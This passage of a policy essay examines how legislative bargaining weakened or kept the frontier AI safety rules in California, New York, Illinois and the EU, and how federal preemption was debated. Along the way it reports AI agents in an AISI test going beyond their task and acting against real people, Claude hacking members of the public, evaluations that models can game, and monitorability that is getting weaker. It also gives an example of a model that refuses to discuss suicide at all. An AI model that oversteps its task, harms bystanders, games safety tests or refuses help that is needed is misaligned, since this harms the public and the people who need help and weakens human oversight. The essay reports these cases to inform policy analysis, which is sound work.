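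Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, summarises the theory of second best as showing that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that when the full optimum is out of reach, meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is the best policy in fairly general circumstances. People often quoted this argument to justify particular policies, but Lipsey disputes it. A safety advocate who calls half of an ideal bill "a step in the right direction" makes roughly Ng's assumption. The theorem also applies outside markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, a work of philosophy, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to abstract principles about what people ought to do.

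Suppose the ideal AI law requires an audit before a company releases a model and another before its own staff start using it, and bargaining removes the audit of internal use. The law now makes releasing a model more expensive than keeping it internal, so a company may keep its strongest models inside for longer, where nobody else can examine them. This is plausible because, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), only Anthropic was using the company's most capable model in July 2026. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to a partial ban in 2001, arguing that it would put less careful projects in the lead.

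The theory of the second best removes the presumption that partial measures help, but it doesn't justify presuming that they fail. Someone who thinks half a bill would do harm still has to explain how, as in the example of internal use, and for many provisions there may be no such explanation.

### Trading issues instead

So far the two sides have had only one issue to bargain over, but legislatures always have more. Suppose the safety advocates value a full-strength rule at 10 and a concession elsewhere, such as a tax break for data centres, at −3. Industry values the rule at −4 and the tax break at +6. If both measures pass, the advocates gain 7 and industry gains 2. If they instead pass only the rule, at half strength, and T is 0.8, the advocates gain nothing and industry loses about 2, assuming that half the rule imposes half the burden.

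This trade still involves a compromise, but it is now over the tax break, which can be divided. Industry will accept the full-strength rule for any tax break worth at least 4, which is two thirds of the one on offer. The sides can settle anywhere between two thirds of the tax break and all of it without weakening the rule.

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in war. In the abstract of *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he claims that under very broad conditions rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly fight. Suppose two states want to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But if the prize is a single object that is worth $100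 to each and can't be divided, the state that goes without it would rather fight, unless the other pays it, say, $50 to stay away.

Fearon accepted that indivisible issues could in principle make war rational, but found this the least convincing of the possible explanations. His examples were abortion in domestic politics and which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, and even these did not wholly convince him. States usually argue about several things at once. They can make side-payments or link one issue to another, and in principle they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon thought that when an issue cannot be divided in practice, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

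AI safety is an unusual case because some of its indivisibility may be physical. If T is 0.8, a half-strength rule won't work, however much political goodwill there is. But Fearon's remedies don't require dividing the rule. Drawing lots would also help. A coin toss between no rule and a full-strength one imposes the same average burden on industry as a half-strength rule, and gives the public a 50 per cent chance of safety instead of none. In practice, legislators can take a similar gamble by holding out for a stronger law after the next election.

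Fearon put more weight on two other reasons why bargains fail, and both could spoil a trade over AI. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Developers know better than legislators what a rule would cost them. If they claim it would cost 8 when it would cost 4, the tax break worth 6 no longer looks like enough, and the deal either collapses or becomes more expensive for everyone else.

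The other is that the parties may be unable to commit themselves, a problem that issue trading solves much less well than indivisibility. A tax break pays out as soon as it takes effect, while an audit rule works only if Congress keeps funding the auditors. If a later Congress cuts the agency's funding too far, the advocates have given up 3 for nothing. They could insist that the tax break expire whenever the agency's budget falls below a certain level, but a later Congress could repeal that condition too.

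The value of 10 also assumes that the rule works. If the advocates put the chance of that at q, the trade is worth 10q − 3 to them, so they should refuse it if q is below 0.3. Even a full-strength rule could have a low q, because everything the advocates are asking for may not be enough for safety. The tax break could also reduce q by speeding up AI development. Trades work best when the concession is unrelated to AI, but most of what AI companies want is related to it.

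The two sides gain 9 between them, but if the tax break costs taxpayers more than that, the country as a whole has lost. Gutmann and Thompson made this complaint about logrolling. It doesn't settle the matter, since taxpayers would presumably pay something to avoid a catastrophe, but it means that a gain for both sides isn't enough to justify the deal.

### Who knows the threshold?

Trading other concessions for a full-strength safety rule works only as well as people can estimate how strong the rule needs to be. Engineers use records of past floods to estimate how high a sea wall should be, then add a safety margin. Nobody has such records for AI systems capable of overpowering people. A margin is also hard to defend in a negotiation because it looks unnecessary to those who have to pay for it.

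Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that no court could check compliance with a law sufficient for safety. The closest thing to a test of this has come since outsiders began examining AI companies' own safety arguments. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic made eight claims to support its view that the risk from misaligned models was low. One was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm unnoticed. Another was that the models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that ran through their behaviour without the company knowing. Several more concerned the chance that safeguards would limit the harm from a misaligned model. These claims are partly substitutes, so more than one would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. But one of the eight was that Anthropic had thought of the right dangers, and the others depend on it.

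Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim of low risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

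Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but did not change their conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found evidence that was either more or less reassuring.

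Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Limited capability is a safeguard, but AI companies are spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, which removes it. In the model, T rises as AI improves, so a rule that was strong enough when legislators negotiated it could be too weak by the time it takes effect.

T may also be rising quickly. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They disagreed on some points but thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

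A law could try to keep up by tightening automatically whenever a model crosses some level of capability. Legislators would not have to guess T in advance, but somebody would have to decide when a model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for AI that automates AI research since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but a legislature would be unwise to tie its law to a threshold that a company can change.

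METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. They were unsure even though METR had far more access than any member of Congress is likely to get. Readers have less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since a safety review that helped competitors move faster would partly defeat its purpose, but it leaves legislators having to take METR's word for a good deal.

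In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra says companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

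AI companies concede part of this. In a research post described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". The company warned that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate, and that results can change with details as minor as whether the questions are multiple-choice. In one of its examples, a test of how a model handles conversations about suicide counts only refusals, so a model that refuses to discuss the subject at all scores well but fails the person who needs help. A law that set a minimum score on that test would make such a model the legally safe one to build.

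If nobody can certify that a system is safe before people use it, the remaining option is to monitor what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking the properties of AI systems that let people catch them misbehaving. Its December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), finds that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

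All this supports Yudkowsky's doubts about checking, at least for now. It damages the case for ordinary regulation less than it may seem, because an inspector can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether staff read the monitors' alerts, and whether the auditors saw the same documents as the board. Nobody knows how far these measures go toward meeting T. Supporters of a law that requires them are betting that they help, and should not describe the law as a guarantee. An audit also achieves little if nobody has to act on its findings.

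### Measures that help in small amounts

The threshold model doesn't fit every safety measure. One exception is incident reporting, a duty to tell a regulator or the public when an AI system does something dangerous. If a flaw causes ten incidents, each at a different company, and each company has an even chance of reporting its own, the chance that outsiders hear of at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. Half-strength reporting is therefore nearly as good as full reporting, even though the same arithmetic made a half-strength rule nearly worthless against a single fatal failure. This assumes that the companies decide independently, and a single company that had all ten incidents could hide them all. Even so, the early reports are usually the most useful, whereas a measure with a threshold does little good until the threshold is reached.

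AISI had an incident of its own in 2026, when AI agents with internet access went outside their task during a test of hacking ability and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported this in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened the agents' internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It published the changes hoping to help others who do similar work. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and began monitoring in real time the web-search tests that still needed it. Neither organisation needed to know T to make these improvements. These improvements don't prove that a reporting law would work, since AISI published its account without one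 and might have fixed the problem without publishing anything.

Reports can also help with threshold requirements. Suppose the threshold, T, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and the parties would settle at 0.5 if they had to decide today. That would give a 50 per cent chance of safety. If reports first revealed the right number, and the parties were willing to go to 0.8 when necessary, the chance would be 100 per cent. The reports help here only by changing what the parties will agree to, so they would help much less if industry refused to go above 0.5 whatever the evidence.

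Cotra makes a similar case for publishing evidence about risk. Companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because privately sharing details with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do. And if evaluators have to show their evidence, it is harder for a company to get away with hiring a sympathetic evaluator. Partial publication can also be useful. METR published its methods, but not its prompts or code, for a major investigation of an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Cotra thinks careful readers could still judge the findings about as well as the investigators could.

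A reporting rule can still be badly designed if it requires companies to report the incidents they find but not to look for them. A company that monitors its systems closely will then have the most to report, while a careless rival can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. This is another example of the second-best problem. A reporting rule may not do much good without a duty to monitor, though even a weak duty would probably produce some reports.

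Companies also tend to interpret their own incidents favorably. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the critic Nathan Calvin faulted Anthropic for a letter to Congress about cases in which Claude had hacked members of the public. In the letter, Anthropic called these cases "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Congress did at least learn of the hacking, and critics could then dispute the explanation.

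Incident reporting is least useful against the danger that worried Yudkowsky most, a first failure that nobody survives to report. It helps only if smaller failures happen first and resemble the large one closely enough for people to learn from them. Several smaller failures happened in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training afterwards to improve safety. Nobody can yet test whether the failures of much more capable systems will resemble these.

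## What did bargaining change in the first frontier AI laws?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Bargaining removed most of the rules in the American drafts that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it mostly kept the rules that make companies tell the public or the government about their safety work. Illinois then restored one of the dropped measures, a yearly outside audit, though no company has to have one before 2028.

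A frontier AI law can include duties to prevent harm, such as a ban on releasing a model that is too risky, and duties to disclose, such as publishing a safety plan. It also sets out what a company pays for breaking the rules or causing harm (liability) and which companies it covers (scope). Legislators compromised on some of these much more readily than on others.

### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to assess whether it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability. Such capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties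 with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

A developer that could not rule out the danger could still go ahead, under stricter conditions. It had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and follow a safety plan. It could not train the model, or later release it, while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive developers' filings and issue safety standards. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations, even if no one had been harmed. A court could order a company to delete its model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Companies that ran large computing clusters had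 to check who was buying enough computing power to train such a model, a milder version of the chip controls that Hibbard proposed in 2003.

Wiener amended SB 1047 heavily on 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division in response to complaints about bureaucratic overhead, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They also removed the perjury penalty and, after start-ups and larger companies objected, a rule about uniform prices. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their plans would work. To reassure open-source developers, Wiener exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt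 someone else's model.

The most important concession was that the state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. A company that skipped its safety tests would pay nothing if neither resulted. That may be tolerable for accidents that people can recover from, since the fear of a fine still discourages some violations. But it is a poor deterrent against the sort of failure Yudkowsky worried about, which might leave no government to impose a fine. The attorney general kept the power to seek a court order before anything went wrong.

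Calvin mostly attributes these changes to unnamed "stakeholders", but one of them, Anthropic (2024), put its position in writing. It had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and objected mainly to combining prescriptive guidance from the Frontier Model Division with enforcement before any harm had occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said the benefits now probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, as the bill kept the customer checks for computing clusters, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered open to abuse.

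The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that reached the governor, still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down.

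In some places the bill had become stronger since February. The first draft asked for third-party audits only "as appropriate", while the last one required an independent audit every year from 2026. The August amendments made companies publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and let the state fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found. The ban on risky models now also covered a company's own use of a model for anything beyond training and testing, which closed much of the loophole for models kept in-house. The main preventive duty removed was the ban on training a model in the first place. The scope had also shrunk to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power.

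So the legislature bargained for more than six months and still produced a bill with a binding core.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

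The August concessions won the Assembly's votes but not the governor's signature. It is hard to know what would have persuaded Newsom. His stated objection was to the basis of the bill, which none of the amendments changed.

A group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the experts' ideas included outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several bills in other states had already moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

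Bargaining also weakened SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one message announcing the bill's main amendments in the summer of 2025 with the words "No liability". That version required companies to hire an outside evaluator, but the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote, and companies now only have to disclose whether they used one. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

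Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risks of using their models internally, and a report with each new frontier model. The law protects whistleblowers, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down.

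SB 53's scope is odd given Newsom's veto message, which criticised the earlier bill for considering only size. SB 53 also relies on size, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version let the attorney general propose that the legislature extend the law to smaller developers. CSIS thinks this clause could have eased Newsom's worry, but it was also removed. A charitable explanation is that a poorly chosen threshold matters less when the duties are light, because making the wrong company publish a report wastes some money, while banning the wrong product could do real damage. A less charitable explanation is that the threshold was never the main objection.

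The maximum fines fell sharply. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model. Under the bill Newsom vetoed, it could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, and up to $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier and much less for the others. But the state can impose the smaller fine even if the violation causes no harm.

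SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but it named loss of control over an AI as a risk in its own right, which SB 1047 had not done. CSIS notes that it was the first of the American bills to do so, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. This danger, which underlies most of the argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard, entered American state law through SB 53.

### New York's rewrite

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to rewrite much of it. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

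An earlier version would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models in the state. CSIS reports that the final text omits this ban, along with the initial bill's requirement to use outside evaluators and its protections for whistleblowers. Earlier versions covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and also some much cheaper ones made by distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output. The distillation provision was probably written with DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost very little. The final act drops distilled models and adopts California's test of $500 million in revenue. It also lowers the maximum fine for repeat offences to $3 million, from $30 million in the version the legislature passed.

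CSIS attributes the loss of the outside evaluations to "fierce opposition" and thinks industry resistance probably explains the loss of the deployment ban, but it names no company. There is therefore less evidence of who asked for what than in California, where Anthropic put its requests in writing. CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had a mild law that its governor would sign, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it.

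The whistleblower clause is the strangest loss, since CSIS describes such protections as cheap and widely accepted. New York did keep a stricter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident.

### Illinois puts audits back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The act adds a yearly independent audit of whether developers with more than $500 million in revenue comply with their own safety frameworks. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary.

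California's legislature had removed the same measure ten months earlier, but the Illinois House passed the bill containing it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and OpenAI endorsed it. One likely reason for the broad support is that most of the bill was familiar by then, so a single addition seemed minor. Another may be that the vote came in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because of what the model could do to other people's software.

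Delay may have made the audit requirement easier to accept. Latham & Watkins says it begins on 1 January 2028, nearly eighteen months after the signing. Lawyers disagree about when many of the other duties begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates most of the duties from 2028, while Wilson Sonsini thinks most begin in January 2027 and only the frameworks and audits come later. Eighteen months is a normal wait for a new law, but it is a real concession if the protection people need is rising as fast as AI improves.

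| | SB 1047, first draft | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevention:** ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Prevention:** ability to shut the model down | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Disclosure:** safety plan | To the state | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| **Disclosure:** serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
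| **Disclosure:** yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| **Liability:** largest fine | 30% of development cost | 30% of computing cost, if harm or imminent risk | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Scope:** models above 10^26 operations | Or of similar ability | And over $100 million | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue |

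### Europe started lower and ended higher

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, began as a set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit. When ChatGPT appeared, the negotiators had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which can serve almost any use. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for these models, but national governments were reluctant, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct.

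The Act combines elements of both positions. CSIS explains that developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations have basic duties about documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The prevention duty therefore survived as law, but the Act states these duties only in broad terms. Their practical meaning depends largely on a Code of Practice that companies may choose whether to sign.

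Much of the argument then moved to the Code, which appeared in 2025. The Code calls for outsiders to evaluate companies' models, and the industry objected that this went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that wrote the rules on reducing risk, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version keeps outside evaluation but lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies could use the second exception often, because the field has so few experts.

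The European rules still cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS uses this count to compare the laws. By that count, Europe's strictest duties applied to about six times as many models as California's law could cover. Developers seldom publish how much computation their models use, so both numbers are probably too low. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as dangerous without new legislation. Newsom had asked for roughly this flexibility, but California dropped it.

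California opened with a much bolder proposal than Europe did, SB 1047, but ended up with a weaker law. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, and that nobody in the European negotiations seriously considered a compulsory shutdown. Two cases prove little, but they are evidence against the common advice to demand twice what you want.

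In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Those rules were due in August 2026 and would move to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Critics can fairly call the Omnibus a retreat, but mostly on high-risk uses. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

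### What the surviving rules do

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI uses xAI to show how California's SB 53 works in practice. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, often talks about AI as a threat to human existence, but the company complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way under the law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

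Anthropic warned in its 2024 letter to Newsom that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 1047 was meant to address this by having courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so a company with a thin plan would have been worse off if something went wrong. Without that link, SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because it can penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks, and vague promises are harder to break.

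Still, the law now requires large developers in California to have a safety plan, publish it, and not lie about it. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that some companies had no safety plan, others had vague ones, and nothing prevented any of them from making misleading statements about their plans or test results. Musk's critics can now compare xAI's framework with its rivals' line by line. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

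A published plan can also be bad, and none of the three state laws sets a minimum standard for one. CSIS cites the non-profit SaferAI, which rated every company's risk management "weak" or "very weak" and gave the best a score of 34 per cent.

The lost ban on release would have mattered most for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. CSIS points out that this decision was entirely the developer's, and that no authority could have compelled it. If SB 1047 had become law, California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a less careful company from releasing such a model, though the court might not have understood the evidence in time.

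Audits in Illinois are supposed to supply some of the missing pressure. Bullock doubts that they will, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. He expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble, in a "race to the bottom" limited only by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any such standards exist for frontier AI, and the state has no explicit power to write them. Bullock still considers the audit clause well designed, but he objects that Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to run a complicated inspection programme for companies in other states.

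Company-paid audits can still have value. Accountants who audit a company's books have the same conflict of interest, but people rely on their reports because regulators and courts can punish the accountants. Illinois can also penalise auditors, although CSIS fears this may deter the independent researchers who would do the job best. SB 1047 addressed Bullock's worry better by requiring a state agency to write binding rules on auditors' independence. New York's financial regulator has some power to make rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock thinks it may struggle to apply them to software companies in California.

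### Were the rules "completely unworkable"?

Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction was about Congress, which has not yet adopted rules of this kind. The state laws are the nearest test, and companies are evidently able to follow them, so the prediction was wrong if it also applies to states.

It was wrong partly because legislators did not try to design the AI themselves, as Yudkowsky feared they would. None of these laws specifies how an AI should learn or what it should want, and none resembles Asimov's laws. They require the developer to write its own safety plan. This avoids politicians choosing a bad design, but it also means that the laws don't independently define a safe one.

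The first draft of SB 1047 came closer to proving Yudkowsky right. It asked developers to rule out hazardous capabilities in a model that did not exist yet. One way to do this was to show that the model would perform worse than another already judged safe, but anyone building the world's most capable model could not do that. Honest developers at the frontier would nearly always have had to use the stricter route, and the certificate would have done little except expose people to perjury charges. The legislature removed the certificate. It also stopped asking developers to specify their tests before training, because testing involves trial and error. Companies had complained about both requirements for their own convenience, and their complaints improved the bill.

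A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly say that SB 53 became workable by requiring little, since companies can satisfy it with a few vague pages. But a law with real duties might also have been workable in 2024. The vetoed version of SB 1047 still had the ban, the shutdown capability and the audits, and Anthropic, which would have had to obey it, judged the burden of compliance feasible. Anthropic was not disinterested, because larger companies can bear such burdens more easily than their rivals, but its judgment is better evidence than a guess.

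### A hollowed-out law or a foundation?

People who think bargaining removed the part that mattered can cite almost every row of the table. The ban on release, the shutdown capability and the large fines are gone, and none of the three states has restored them. CSIS, which is broadly friendly to the state laws, calls the measures that won the widest acceptance a "minimum common denominator". If safety has a high threshold, the remaining rules may fall far short of it. Copying between states makes this worse, since New York weakened its bill to match California's.

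On a more favourable reading, disclosure was the right place to start. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that compulsory transparency at least holds developers to their safety commitments. Incident reports and published plans are also among the few measures that do some good even when weakened, so it makes sense to save them from a bad negotiation. Other legislatures did copy the rules. Illinois used them as a base for something stronger, and a federal draft from June 2026 repeats some of SB 53's wording almost verbatim.

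The alternative to SB 53 was probably more than two years without a law, or an attempt to win the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and his term ran until January 2027. SB 53 is a modest gain over that alternative, though its critics tend to compare it with SB 1047 instead. SB 1047 also shows that ordinary legislative bargaining can leave a law's core intact. Wiener traded away a great deal in 2024 but kept the main duties, which were lost only when Newsom vetoed the bill at the final step.

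It is still uncertain whether the mild laws will grow stronger. Illinois added audits, but Virginia replaced a bill to license independent auditors with a study of the idea, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Michigan bill would also require outside audits, but it was not close to passing in mid-2026, and CSIS thinks the audits may be dropped, as California's were.

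## Should federal safety rules be bought by giving up state laws?

The state laws can grow stronger only if Congress does not override them. Congress has the power to do so, called preemption, and much of the technology industry wants it to use that power on AI. Many safety advocates want federal rules, so one possible compromise is for Congress to regulate frontier developers while the states give up some of their own laws. Congress had passed no such bill by early December 2026, but the proposed terms had changed. Under the 2025 terms, the states would have lost nearly all their AI laws for ten years in return for almost nothing. The three leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

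### Ten years for nothing

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but allowed laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators compromised by cutting the ten years to five, which did little to satisfy people who objected that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

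The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators had little reason to defend a provision that was about to lose. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill and failed.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". The White House lobbied individual states too. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a Republican state lawmaker, Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's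 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework that also called for protecting children. This kind of issue trading could in principle have won over people who cared little about frontier AI. But Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the parties had already split over whether two of the broader children's safety bills, KOSA and COPPA 2.0, should override state law. Many states have their own laws protecting children from chatbots, so a weak federal law that displaced them could leave children worse off. Offering federal child protections is unlikely to win over opponents of preemption if they suspect those protections would also override state laws.

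### What Obernolte and Trahan traded

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan had long favoured more oversight of AI.

Bullock reports that Trahan gave Anthropic's Mythos model as the reason for joining him. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities in April made a federal rule seem more urgent to people who had been content to wait. It also prompted the White House, which had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, to set up a voluntary programme to test models' hacking abilities before release. Officials talked of compulsory licensing like that for new drugs. Later in June,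 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model.

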